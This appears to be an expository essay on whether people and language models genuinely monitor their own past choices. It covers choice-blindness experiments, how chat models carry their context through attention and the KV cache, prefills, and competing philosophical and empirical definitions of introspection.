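# Do People and Language Models Genuinely Monitor Their Own Past Choices?

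## Metacognition, choices and what a chat model keeps of its past

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes, such as judging whether a decision just made was right. The monitoring part is called self-monitoring. One way to test self-monitoring is to misinform people about a choice they have just made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to pick the better of two chatbot answers. One participant read two answers about why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and picked the one that explained a link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which describes Lucifer itself as a planet, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The participant did not object, and in their written justification they praised the answer as "specific and accurate" for its line about the brightest object in the sky after the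 moon and the sun.

Wu also tried this on DeepSeek-V3, a language model. The model had picked Response B and dismissed Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive". Wu then asked what made A the stronger response, as if the model had preferred it. Although its earlier verdict was still in the conversation, just before the question, the model replied that A was focused and clear and that B brought in a confusing tangent.

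Both cases are illustrations and don't show how often this happens. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to report such a swap, and telling a person or model that it made a choice it did not make is a misattribution. Another person or model might have answered, "No, I picked the other one." That reply could have several sources, even though it would look like self-monitoring. The person might remember deciding, or might find the displayed answer too poor to have been their pick. The model might have compared the claim with the text of its earlier reply, which any reader of the conversation could do.

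### Monitoring and control

Much of the vocabulary here comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, a framework for studying how people judge and manage their own memory. It splits cognition into two levels. The object level does ordinary work such as learning a word, searching memory or picking between two answers. The meta level contains a model of that work, but the object level has no model of the meta level. In monitoring, information from the object level changes the meta level's model. In control, the meta level starts, continues or stops something at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare the pair to a telephone handset, with control as speaking and monitoring as listening.

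A student learning vocabulary monitors her learning by judging how well she knows a word, and controls it by studying the word further if she thinks she doesn't know it well enough for the exam. Her judgment can be badly wrong. Nelson and a colleague told students to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a later test, and the students then recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens leave open whether motivation also played a part.

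Nelson and Narens conclude from such results that psychologists should treat self-reports as data that need an explanation. They compare this to the way someone who works in optics studies a telescope to find out where its image is good and where it distorts, while an early astronomer took the view to be accurate. On that approach, neither a confident "yes, I chose B" nor a confident objection settles what went on inside the person or model. They also sketch a "spylike" mechanism, which monitors a system but has no control over it. A person or model built like that could register a swapped choice and carry on as if nothing had happened.

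Researchers who study language models use the word "metacognition" more loosely. In their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no clear definition and note that many papers apply the term to any model that reflects on its output and revises it. Correcting a mistake this way is useful, but the correction alone is weak evidence that the model monitored its own processing, because a different model could have corrected the same text.

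### What did I choose, why, and was it right?

A question about a past choice can be about what the choice was, why the person made it, or whether it was right. People confuse these questions, and they can answer one correctly but another incorrectly. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu recounts, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. Presumably any of them could have pointed to the pair they had picked, but their explanation for picking it was a confabulation, a sincere but false story about what one did or why.

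Remembering a choice is also different from judging whether it was right. A person can remember a choice perfectly and now think it was a mistake. Researchers usually study this judgment by asking for confidence and comparing it with the facts. Liu and colleagues distinguish sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, from calibration, which is whether confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model could do well on both measures and still be unable to identify which answer it gave ten minutes ago.

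People can substitute a new judgment for a memory of a past choice. Someone who has forgotten their choice can look at both options again, decide that A is better, conclude that they must have chosen A, and report this as a memory. The report will be correct as long as their preference has not changed, and to an observer it looks the same as remembering.

### How a chat model carries its past

What could a language model retain of an earlier choice? Its design limits the possibilities quite tightly.

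A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user's messages and the model's own replies form one sequence of tokens. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so the application continues a conversation by resending the earlier messages with each new one. Developers can instead let OpenAI's servers store the history and send only an identifier, but the earlier tokens still count as input to the new request.

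Suppose the user has asked whether A or B is better, and the model is about to produce the letter. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. These numbers are the activations. From the activations at the last position, the final layer gives every token i in the vocabulary a score z, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

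p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If A scores 2, B scores 1 and everything else scores far lower, A gets a probability of about 73% and B about 27%. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the sequence, and runs the network again to get the next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

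The draw happens outside the network. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the causal order as token history, model state, token scores, token selection, next token. A hundred runs of the example would yield roughly 73 As and 27 Bs, yet the activations up to the draw would be identical in all of them. Those activations contain the leaning towards A, but they cannot contain the fact that a particular run produced B, because the network gets that information only when it processes the B as its next input.

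Shkolnikov illustrates the point with a guessing game. A user asks the model to choose a number between 1 and 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". A few questions later, the user asks for the number and the model answers "7". If the temperature is zero until the final answer and above zero for that answer, repeated games can end in different numbers even though they were identical up to that point. So the model had not settled on a number before it answered, and any reason it then gives for having picked 7 may be a confabulation. A choice the model has written down, such as a letter, is a better case because the choice, at least, is in the text.

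Later tokens still need some way to draw on earlier ones. Attention provides it, and it is the only operation that does, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding (2026)* sets out. At each layer every position produces a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors. Position t compares its query q_t with the key k_j of every position j up to and including its own, and takes a weighted average of the values v_j:

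α_tj = softmax over j of (q_t · k_j / √d)

o_t = Σ_{j ≤ t} α_tj v_j

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The better a query matches a position's key, the more that position's value contributes to the current position. Each step uses only the newest query but needs the keys and values of all earlier positions again. *Tensor Methods for Language Models (2026)* gives this as the reason software caches past keys and values but not past queries.

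The cache can hold conclusions the model has already drawn as well as the words themselves. *Models Take Notes at Prefill (2026)* tested this by changing one value that the model's decision depended on. Refreshing only the cache entries for that value hardly changed the decision. On Llama-3.1-8B, the measured recovery was −0.028, where 1 would be a complete switch to the new value. Recomputing everything after the value as well produced complete recovery. The model had already worked out its conclusion at later positions, such as punctuation marks and line breaks, and the final answer drew on it there. An earlier decision can therefore leave internal states that affect what the model writes afterwards, and these states are the natural place to look for a stored trace of a choice.

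### Rebuilding the cache from the text

Those states can be recomputed from the tokens, though, so they are not a separate record of the past. In the lowest layer, the activations at a position depend only on the token there. Each layer then applies fixed weights to the results of the layer below, with no randomness, and keys and values are fixed functions of the activations. The same tokens in the same model thus produce the same cache. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, 30 tokens generated with the cache all matched the 30 generated by recomputing everything from scratch. Operators of language models rely on this when memory runs short, since a server can discard a conversation's cache and rebuild it later from the saved tokens (*Making Preemption Productive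 in Long-Output LLM Serving*, 2026).

In theory, a model computes exactly the same result with or without a reused cache. On real hardware the results can differ slightly, because numbers get rounded and the order of operations can vary. In *Positions Are Not Facts (2026)*, twelve runs without a reused cache gave the same outputs as the runs with one, but the raw scores for the first output token differed by up to 0.31. A difference that large could change which token the model chooses when the top scores are nearly tied.

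More important for questions about past choices, rebuilding the cached states requires the whole text. *MEMENTO* (2026) is about models that summarise stretches of their own reasoning and then continue with the original stretch hidden. The model computes each summary's cached states while it can still attend to the original reasoning. When the researchers recomputed those states without the hidden reasoning but kept the summaries' wording the same, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so the original states had carried information that was missing from the wording.

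An experimenter can change "A" to "B" in a model's earlier reply and send the conversation back. The model's states from the edit onwards then depend on the edited text. The states before the edit are unchanged, and they include any leaning towards A that the model had just before it answered.

### When the chain of thought drops out

Many models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer. Suppose a model writes a page of reasoning about why A beats B and then answers "A". If the user replies "so you preferred B", the model's input may or may not still include that page, depending on the provider and the model.

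According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the developer guide for its V4 models, reasoning from earlier turns is left out of the next turn unless the model called a tool. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that Claude Opus from version 4.5 and Claude Sonnet from version 4.6 keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older versions keep only the reasoning from the current turn. OpenAI changed its default with GPT-5.6, which receives available reasoning from earlier turns, unlike its predecessors. Moonshot AI tells developers to send the Kimi K3 model's complete replies back to it, including the reasoning. The newer models therefore mostly keep their reasoning, but a result from an older model may come from one that no longer had access to the reasoning behind its earlier answers.

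Removing the reasoning changes the activations the model computes at the point where the answer begins, because the reasoning came before the answer. The model's leaning at that point may then differ from the one that produced the "A". It is closer to what the model would have favoured had it answered without thinking.

If the reasoning is kept, the model may be working from text that the experimenter cannot read. Anthropic says that developers who use Claude see at most a summary of it. Its newest models also tie each block of reasoning to the exact conversation before it, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. If someone alters an earlier message, all the reasoning after that message fails a check, and the request either returns an error or goes ahead without that reasoning.

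### Prefills

A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. Anthropic defines it through the way requests work: when the last message in a request belongs to the assistant, the model's reply continues directly from the end of that message. Anthropic's *Messages* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with "The best answer is (" already in the assistant's turn. The model has only to supply the letter. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the first pass in which a model processes its prompt, and *Models Take Notes at Prefill* uses the word that way.)

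Developers adopted the technique for practical reasons. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing a format or keeping the model in character during role play. An experimenter can also fill in the letter, then ask the model about "its" choice. According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.6 on reject a prefill at the end of a request, so outside researchers have to run such tests on earlier versions or other models. Developers can still write the assistant's side of earlier turns because they supply the conversation history.

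A planted letter and a sampled letter reach the network as the same token. The two cases can differ in how well the letter fits the text before it, and in how strongly the activations just before it favoured that letter over the alternative.

When people or models reject a false account of their own choice, are they using something left over from the original decision, or are they relying on a written record, noticing something odd about the situation, or working out afresh what they must have chosen?

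## What would count as genuine monitoring of a past choice

A friend tells Maria that she booked restaurant B last week. Maria correctly replies that she booked A. Four processes could have led her to that answer.

She might be reading the record, for instance by checking the confirmation email on her phone. Her friend could have answered just as well from the same email. A language model reads the record when it finds "A" in its own earlier turn.

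She might be noticing that the claim is odd. If B is a steakhouse and nobody in her family eats meat, the claim sounds wrong before she has thought about her own booking, and it would sound equally wrong if it were about her brother. Someone can notice that something is unusual without knowing what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, inserted concepts directly into the activations of language models and asked the models whether they detected one. Qwen3-235B could often detect that a concept had been inserted, but when it named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" about three-quarters of the time.

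Maria may instead have forgotten the booking and be working out the choice again. She compares the two menus, finds that she prefers A, and concludes that she must have booked A.

Finally, deciding on A may have left a trace in her memory, and her answer may draw on it. Reading this stored trace is the strongest candidate for genuine monitoring because the decision influences her answer through something inside her, rather than through an email or a fresh look at the menus.

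### How to tell the explanations apart

Maria gives the same answer in all four cases, so an experimenter has to change the situation and see whether the answer changes with it. The table lists four such changes and what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | The record is gone | The text is someone else's | The original choice was close | Internal states change but the text does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
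| Reading the record | Answers become guesses | Reports another agent's recorded choice equally well, and accepts a planted choice as its own | No effect | No effect, as long as the agent can still read |
| Noticing an oddity | Rejects only claims that sound strange in themselves | Objects to odd text whoever wrote it, and misses text that fits | Misses most swaps, because both options seem normal | May report that something is wrong, but not what |
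| Working the choice out again | Right whenever the present preference matches the past choice | Claims whatever it would choose now, whoever chose it | Right about as often as a guess | Changes only if the present preference changes |
| Reading a stored trace | Right if the trace survives | Recognises only its own choices | Right if the trace holds the outcome | Follows the altered trace, even against the text |

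These predictions assume that a single process produces the answer, but a real answer can draw on several. A faint memory of booking A might prompt Maria to check her email. An experiment can still show that one process contributes to the answer without ruling out the others.

### Why close choices are the best test

Suppose an agent picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The experimenter deletes the record and asks the agent what it picked. If the agent knows its own tastes but has kept nothing from this particular choice, it can always say "A", and it will be right 60% of the time. It can also choose afresh and report the result. The new choice then matches the old one with probability

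0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

so it will be right 52% of the time. An agent with a stored trace of the outcome could be right every time.

If an agent picks A 60% of the time, no strategy that lacks information about the particular choice can beat 60% accuracy. An agent that answers "A" with probability q, whatever it picked, has an accuracy of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which peaks at 0.6 when q is 1. Accuracy reliably above 60% therefore means that the answer carries some information about the particular choice. The clearest evidence comes from the trials in which the agent picked B. An agent that always says "A" gets all of these wrong, one that chooses afresh gets 40% of them right, and one with a perfect trace of its choice gets all of them right.

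If the agent instead picks A 95% of the time, always saying "A" is right 95% of the time and choosing afresh is right 90.5% of the time, so even a perfect trace can improve accuracy only slightly. An imperfect trace is also easier to detect when the choice is close. If a trace survives on a quarter of trials and the agent says "A" on the rest, accuracy rises from 60% to 70% at 60/40, but only from 95% to 96.25% at 95/5, which takes far more trials to detect. Close choices also make oddities rarer, since neither option looks out of character.

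The calculation assumes that the 60% still holds when the question is asked. If Maria chose the larger meal because she was hungry, and she is still hungry a minute later, she will probably choose it again. Her new choices will then match her earlier ones more than 52% of the time, even if she remembers none of them. A careful experimenter would ask some participants to choose again and others to recall their choice, then check whether recall matches the original choices more often. A close choice might also leave a weaker trace than an easy one, so failure on close choices alone wouldn't rule out traces of other choices.

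Wu found that models accepted a false account of their choice more often when their original preference had been weak, even though the original answer was still in the conversation. A model that relied only on that record would be right equally often for weak and strong preferences, so some models' present preferences may be influencing what they say about the past.

### What a chat model can have left

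Deleting only the record is harder with a chat model than with a person. The model's cached states are computed from the text, so if the application removes the letter and resends the conversation, no trace of the letter remains.

Shkolnikov tested a more extreme case by running the secret-choice game with ten options on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The choice never appeared in the text, and when the models later had to name it, their answers spread over the ten options. In another version, the text stated the model's secret choice, and the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When the choice came from the model's own sampling and was part of the conversation, the model went on to favour it about 99% of the time.

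Models can claim to have a hidden choice even when they have none. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes five games in which ChatGPT was supposed to keep a secret number while the user guessed. ChatGPT claimed to have a number in all five. When the user asked for it, ChatGPT invented one in four games and said it had forgotten in the other. The sample is tiny, but the result fits what Shkolnikov found. People seem to be different. As *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a person who picks a number from one to ten and then says whether it is greater than five must have the number in mind to compare them.

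A chat model does have the leaning that its activations held just before it wrote the letter, and this can help it spot a swap. Suppose an experimenter swaps the letter in half of the conversations, and the model has to say which letters are its own from the leaning alone. If it leaned 60/40 towards A, its best policy is to accept every "A" and reject every "B", which is right 60% of the time. With a 99/1 leaning, the same policy is right 99% of the time. A trace of the outcome would therefore be easiest to detect on close choices, where a trace of the leaning helps least.

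The model can also recompute its leaning by processing the question and the two options again. A stored leaning and a recomputed one give the same answers as long as the text stays the same and nobody interferes with the activations. To tell which one the model is using, researchers have to change the stored states and leave the text alone, so the last column of the table matters most for language models.

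### Definitions of introspection

Most researchers in this area ask whether models can introspect, meaning know their own internal states. This is a broader question than whether models can monitor their past choices. Researchers define introspection differently, and which of the four explanations would qualify depends on the definition.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) offer the most permissive definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their main example is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land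 animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about stampeding hordes and "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a causal link because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the judgment. They don't accept another Gemini model's claim that it read its poem aloud several times while writing it, which they attribute to imitation of human writers.

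On this definition, reading the record can count as introspection. The model's preference for A causes it to write "A", and the written "A" causes it to report that it preferred A.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a self-report can be correct and caused by the state it describes without being introspection. For example, if an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up, the person can correctly report a fever without introspecting. Song and colleagues require a process that is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. They repeated the test of whether models can report their own sampling temperature on four newer models, asking for either a factual or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a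 high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures.

Song and colleagues look for a form of privileged access, a source of information about oneself that an equally informed outsider lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise without watching their own behaviour. In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, Binder, Chua and colleagues require the knowledge to originate in the model's internal states and not in its training data. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* compares a model with a rival model that has the same resources and can see the first model's inputs and outputs.

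When the test is about a past choice, it matters which outsider the model is compared with. An outsider who reads a single conversation may not know that the model prefers A, so a model that works out its choice again will have an advantage. That advantage disappears if the outsider can ask the model the same question a hundred times and learn the 60/40 split. A model with a stored trace of the outcome would do better than either outsider, provided that neither could read the record.

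Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, has four criteria for a model's description of its own state:

- Accuracy: the description must be true.
- Grounding: it must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training.
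- Internality: the influence must not run through the model's own output. This excludes a model that reads its own strange replies and concludes that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules.
- Metacognitive representation: the model must register a fact about its own state before or while it reports it.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with a thought experiment. Researchers stimulate neurons that push a model to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model starts with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it add "love". The answer is correct, but the model hasn't recognised anything about itself. It is better to ask whether the model notices an unexpected thought, because a push towards "love" does not directly produce a "yes". Lindsey says the experiments provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

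Reading the record doesn't meet the internality criterion. Working the choice out again doesn't meet the grounding criterion when the question is about the original decision. If Maria had booked B but preferred A today, she would still say "A". Noticing an oddity might meet the first three criteria for the report "something is unusual", but it can't support the report "I chose A". A stored trace could meet all four criteria, but it isn't guaranteed to.

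Grounding is also difficult to test. If an experimenter changes a model's internal state and the model's report changes to match, the intervention may still have changed the report by another route. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a forum post, describes several ways this could happen. Training a model to take risks might also train it to say "I am risk-seeking", and it would go on saying so even if it stopped taking risks. Inserting the concept "bread" might make a model talk about bread without making it aware of anything. The same worry applies to past choices, since an intervention that strengthens a leaning towards A might also make the model more likely to say "yes, I chose A", without that answer being based on the leaning.

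Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reduce the requirements to two. The first is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal. The second is second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another. They argue that privileged access isn't enough because everything a language model does uses its hidden states. A model uses them to classify a film review as negative, for example, but nobody would say it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment.

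Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to what programmers call reflection. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model could imitate this in its reports by following a simple rule, such as printing "my activations were altered" whenever its activations became unusually large. It would often be right without representing the activations as its own. Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that a model is doing more than following such a rule. An internal state that represents abnormal processing should respond to different kinds of it. The model should also use that state for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. Finally, the state should respond to abnormal processing even when the usual cue, such as large activations, is absent.

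A stored trace of a choice may not meet this requirement either. Suppose that choosing A leaves a model with a slight tilt towards A, which makes it more likely to answer "A" when asked what it chose. That answer comes from a trace of the decision and could be right more than 60% of the time, but the tilt represents nothing about a choice. A second-order state would represent something closer to "A is what I chose", and the model could use it to answer differently worded questions or to reject a false account. Accuracy above 60% is therefore good evidence of a trace, but evidence of monitoring in Singh and colleagues' sense would also have to show how the model uses that trace.

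### Do people have this kind of access?

Philosophers disagree about whether people's knowledge of their own minds would satisfy the stricter definitions. David Armstrong and William Lycan defended inner-sense theories, which treat introspection as a kind of perception. On this view, the mind scans its own states, so a person asked about a past choice could scan a stored trace of it. Singh and colleagues criticize claims that models have this sort of dedicated capacity.

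In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues instead that people learn about their own attitudes by applying to themselves the ability they use to read other people's minds. A review of his book on this theory, *The Opacity of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews places him in the tradition of Gilbert Ryle, who held that people find out about themselves in principle the same ways they find out about others, though they may have more evidence in their own case. Maria might remember hearing herself say "A, please" on the phone. That memory would be a stored trace, but on Carruthers's view she would still have to interpret it to learn what she had decided. Working out what one must have chosen would then be a normal part of self-knowledge, not a sign that it had failed.

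Alex Byrne gives another account, called transparency, on which you find out whether you believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining, without looking inward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection notes that such accounts are hard to reconcile with the common idea that introspection must be direct, so their supporters may reject strong versions of that idea. Transparency works well for present beliefs, because considering the question usually settles what you believe, but less well for past choices, where it amounts to working the choice out again. Maria can look at the menus and find out which restaurant she prefers now, but she can't find out from them which one she picked last week, particularly if the decision was close.

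Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, adopts the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's view that a person who introspects can't be wrong about whose mental state it is. You might misdescribe your pain, but you can't feel it and wonder whether it belongs to someone else. Zakharova argues that language models lack this immunity because they base their self-reports on text that could equally support a judgment about another system, and that they also lack a persisting subject whose states these could be. Comșa and Shanahan recognise a related difficulty, which is that any model could receive another model's conversation and carry on as if it had taken part. They partly avoid it by asking for the sentence and the self-report within a single reply, which isn't possible in most tests of past choices.

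Her ownership argument is strongest when a model learns of its choice by reading the record. If a model had a stored trace that planted text couldn't produce, it would have better grounds for treating a choice as its own. People may not be perfectly immune to error about whose choice it was either, when the choice is in the past. Shoemaker's claim is about present mental states, such as feeling a pain, rather than remembered choices, such as which restaurant you booked.

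### Is the standard fair to models?

People would fail some of these tests. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's…*, a 2026 forum post, describes a control that most accounts of Nisbett and Wilson's work leave out. They gave people lists of words that could influence their later answers, then asked which lists had done so. They also asked outsiders to predict which lists would have an effect. The outsiders' predictions closely matched what the participants said about themselves, but didn't match the real effects. In another study, the experimenter set one of the two cords in a puzzle swinging, as if by accident, and most people solved the puzzle within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them said the swinging cord had helped, even when the experimenter pressed them.

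By Song and colleagues' definition, the people in the word study were not introspecting, since outsiders gave the same explanations. A comment under *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* makes a similar point about grounding, which is that people also fill in their mental states from theory. But in these studies the researchers asked people why they had given an answer or how they had solved a puzzle, not what they had chosen, so the results don't show that people lack access to their past choices.

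Another objection is to the ban on using the model's own output. A comment on the forum post *Introspection in LLMs* points out that this limits the model to what it can compute in a single run of the network, before it produces the next token. People don't have this limit because they can talk to themselves silently, and Comșa and Shanahan compare a model's hidden reasoning to this inner monologue. If a model privately writes "I'll pick 7" and consults the note later, it has a real choice to report, even though the user can't see it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) argues that language agents need a private working memory for such tasks.

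Such a note would make the model more reliable, but anyone with access to it could answer the question equally well. The model would still be reading a record, though a private one. That conclusion seems reasonable if it also applies to a person with a diary. The demanding standard is fair when the question is how an answer came about and people face the same test, but it would be unfair to conclude from a model's failure that it lacks an ability people have without checking that people pass.

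### Why this matters to theories of consciousness

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, such as David Rosenthal's, a mental state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state, so a person consciously prefers A only if something in their mind represents the preference as their own. The requirement for second-order representation gets so much attention because a model that met it would have something central to consciousness on these theories. Passing a test of self-monitoring would still not establish that the model was conscious. The test might have detected only a simple rule like the one that reacts to large activations, and many researchers reject higher-order theories. Accurate self-knowledge might also occur without any experience. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a forum essay, describes a hypothetical person with "introspective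 blindsight", who reliably guesses facts about their own mind without any feeling of looking inward. Comșa and Shanahan likewise distinguish the process that produces a self-report from any experience that might accompany it, and Lindsey does not claim that models have subjective experience.

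## People shown a choice they did not make

Research on swapped choices grew out of an older question about whether people know why they do what they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually answer by looking for a plausible cause, much as an observer would, and so are right only when the real cause is obvious and plausible. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs. But when the researchers asked why they had said "Tide", they answered that it was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

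Nisbett and Wilson took care that participants in these studies were fully aware of their own responses, so the results concern only their reasons for those responses. By contrast, someone who misses a swapped choice has lost track of the choice itself. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, argues that people who take the study to show that introspection is untrustworthy have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about.

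An experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson review, comes closer to memory for a past choice. Students wrote essays against their own opinion, and those who felt they had a free choice moved towards the position in the essay. The researchers then asked the students what opinion they had held a week earlier. The control group remembered accurately, but the essay writers reported their new opinion as the one they had held all along. This is what one would expect if they were working out their past opinion from their present one.

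When Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers directly whether the position of the stockings could have influenced them, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. Later research on swapped choices has the same problem, because people who deny something or don't mention it may be unaware of it or may prefer not to say it.

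### The card trick

The stocking study shows an effect of position only across the whole group. Nobody can show that position decided a particular shopper's choice, so nobody can show that her explanation was false. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Swapping the chosen item avoids the stocking study's problem because the experimenter knows that a particular participant is explaining a choice they never made.

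In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested 120 people with a card trick. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He laid the photographs down, covered the chosen one with his sleeve, and slid the card hidden behind it across the table. The switch took about two seconds. The participant picked up the card, which showed the face they had rejected, and had to say at once why they had chosen it. Each participant saw 15 pairs. The experimenter swapped the faces on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth, and also asked participants to explain three choices he had not swapped.

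Two participants saw through the trick because the experimenter fumbled it, which left 118 people and 354 swaps. The researchers counted any hint that something had gone wrong with the choice as noticing, and by that generous standard participants noticed 46 swaps, or 13%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Unlimited time helped, but participants with unlimited time still noticed no more than 27% of swaps when the faces were dissimilar. Across all conditions, similarity between the faces made no difference to how often participants noticed.

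Afterwards the researchers interviewed everyone, starting with open questions and becoming more pointed. Asking whether anything had seemed odd would have added only one detection. The researchers then described the swaps and let anyone who now said they had noticed pick out the faces they thought had been swapped. Participants had detected no more than 26% of swaps, counting every kind of detection, including picks by people who also named untouched faces. According to The Psychologist, Petter Johansson said the interviews confirmed that the effect was real, and that fear of speaking up did not explain it. The researchers also asked participants who had raised no suspicion to imagine an experiment with swapped faces. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% thought they would notice.

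People explained the swapped choices much as they explained their real ones. Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain the explanations were. Some explanations of the swapped choices could only have been about the wrong face, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. These show that part of the original decision could still influence what a participant said after the swap. We can't tell from the words whether the participant had noticed the swap and was politely defending the original pick, or had noticed nothing. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", would have suited either woman.

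The card in the participant's hand is in effect a false record of their choice. Anyone who relies on the card to answer will accept it as the one they chose. The 13% therefore measures how often people openly contradicted a convincing record that they had no reason to doubt. Johansson and colleagues write that if they had told people to look for swaps, most would have spotted them immediately.

### Jam, moral views and later preferences

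People rarely have to choose between strangers' faces, so researchers soon tested other kinds of choices. For his dissertation, *Choice Blindness* (2006), Johansson and his colleagues had supermarket shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, pick a favourite, and then sample it again after the experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the containers. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. In studies of moral and political attitudes, experimenters reversed people's survey answers and asked them to explain the new ones. According to Wu, people noticed between 33% and 50% of these reversals at the time, and some defended the opposite of what they had just said on contested issues.

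People notice swaps far more often with some kinds of choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps. In another, people answered questions about their own misdeeds, such as cheating in an exam, and caught nearly every altered answer. Familiarity and personal importance presumably help, since they give people more to remember and more reason to object.

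Accepting a swap can also change what people prefer afterwards. Wu cites experiments in which a swapped face affected later choices between the same faces, and others in which reversed political answers shifted voting intentions. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, point out a flaw in the earlier face experiments. Participants had always rated the supposedly chosen face first, so anyone who gave a face a higher rating just because it came first would have seemed to change their preference.

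Taya and colleagues removed this flaw in an experiment with 32 people in Singapore. Each participant chose one face from each of 20 pairs and typed explanations for ten of the choices, five of which the computer had swapped. About six minutes later, they rated every face separately in random order. People rated the face they had really chosen higher than the one they had rejected by 0.68 standard deviations when they had only chosen, 0.91 when they had also explained their real choice, and 0.38 when they had explained a swapped one. So the swap weakened the original preference, though on average it didn't reverse it. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the effect had gone, with differences of 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55.

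A shift like this makes memory for choices harder to study. A participant who has forgotten their pick and infers it from their present preference is now more likely to name the wrong face, and because that answer matches the false record, they would feel no conflict. Grassi and colleagues suggest a more deliberate process, in which people who were never very sure see the other option, decide it is fine too, and knowingly change their minds.

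### Swapped answers from a chatbot

Wu ran an online experiment with 50 people, including the participant who praised the wrong answer about Lucifer and the morning star. Each person compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On four of these trials, the next page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked for a written justification. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

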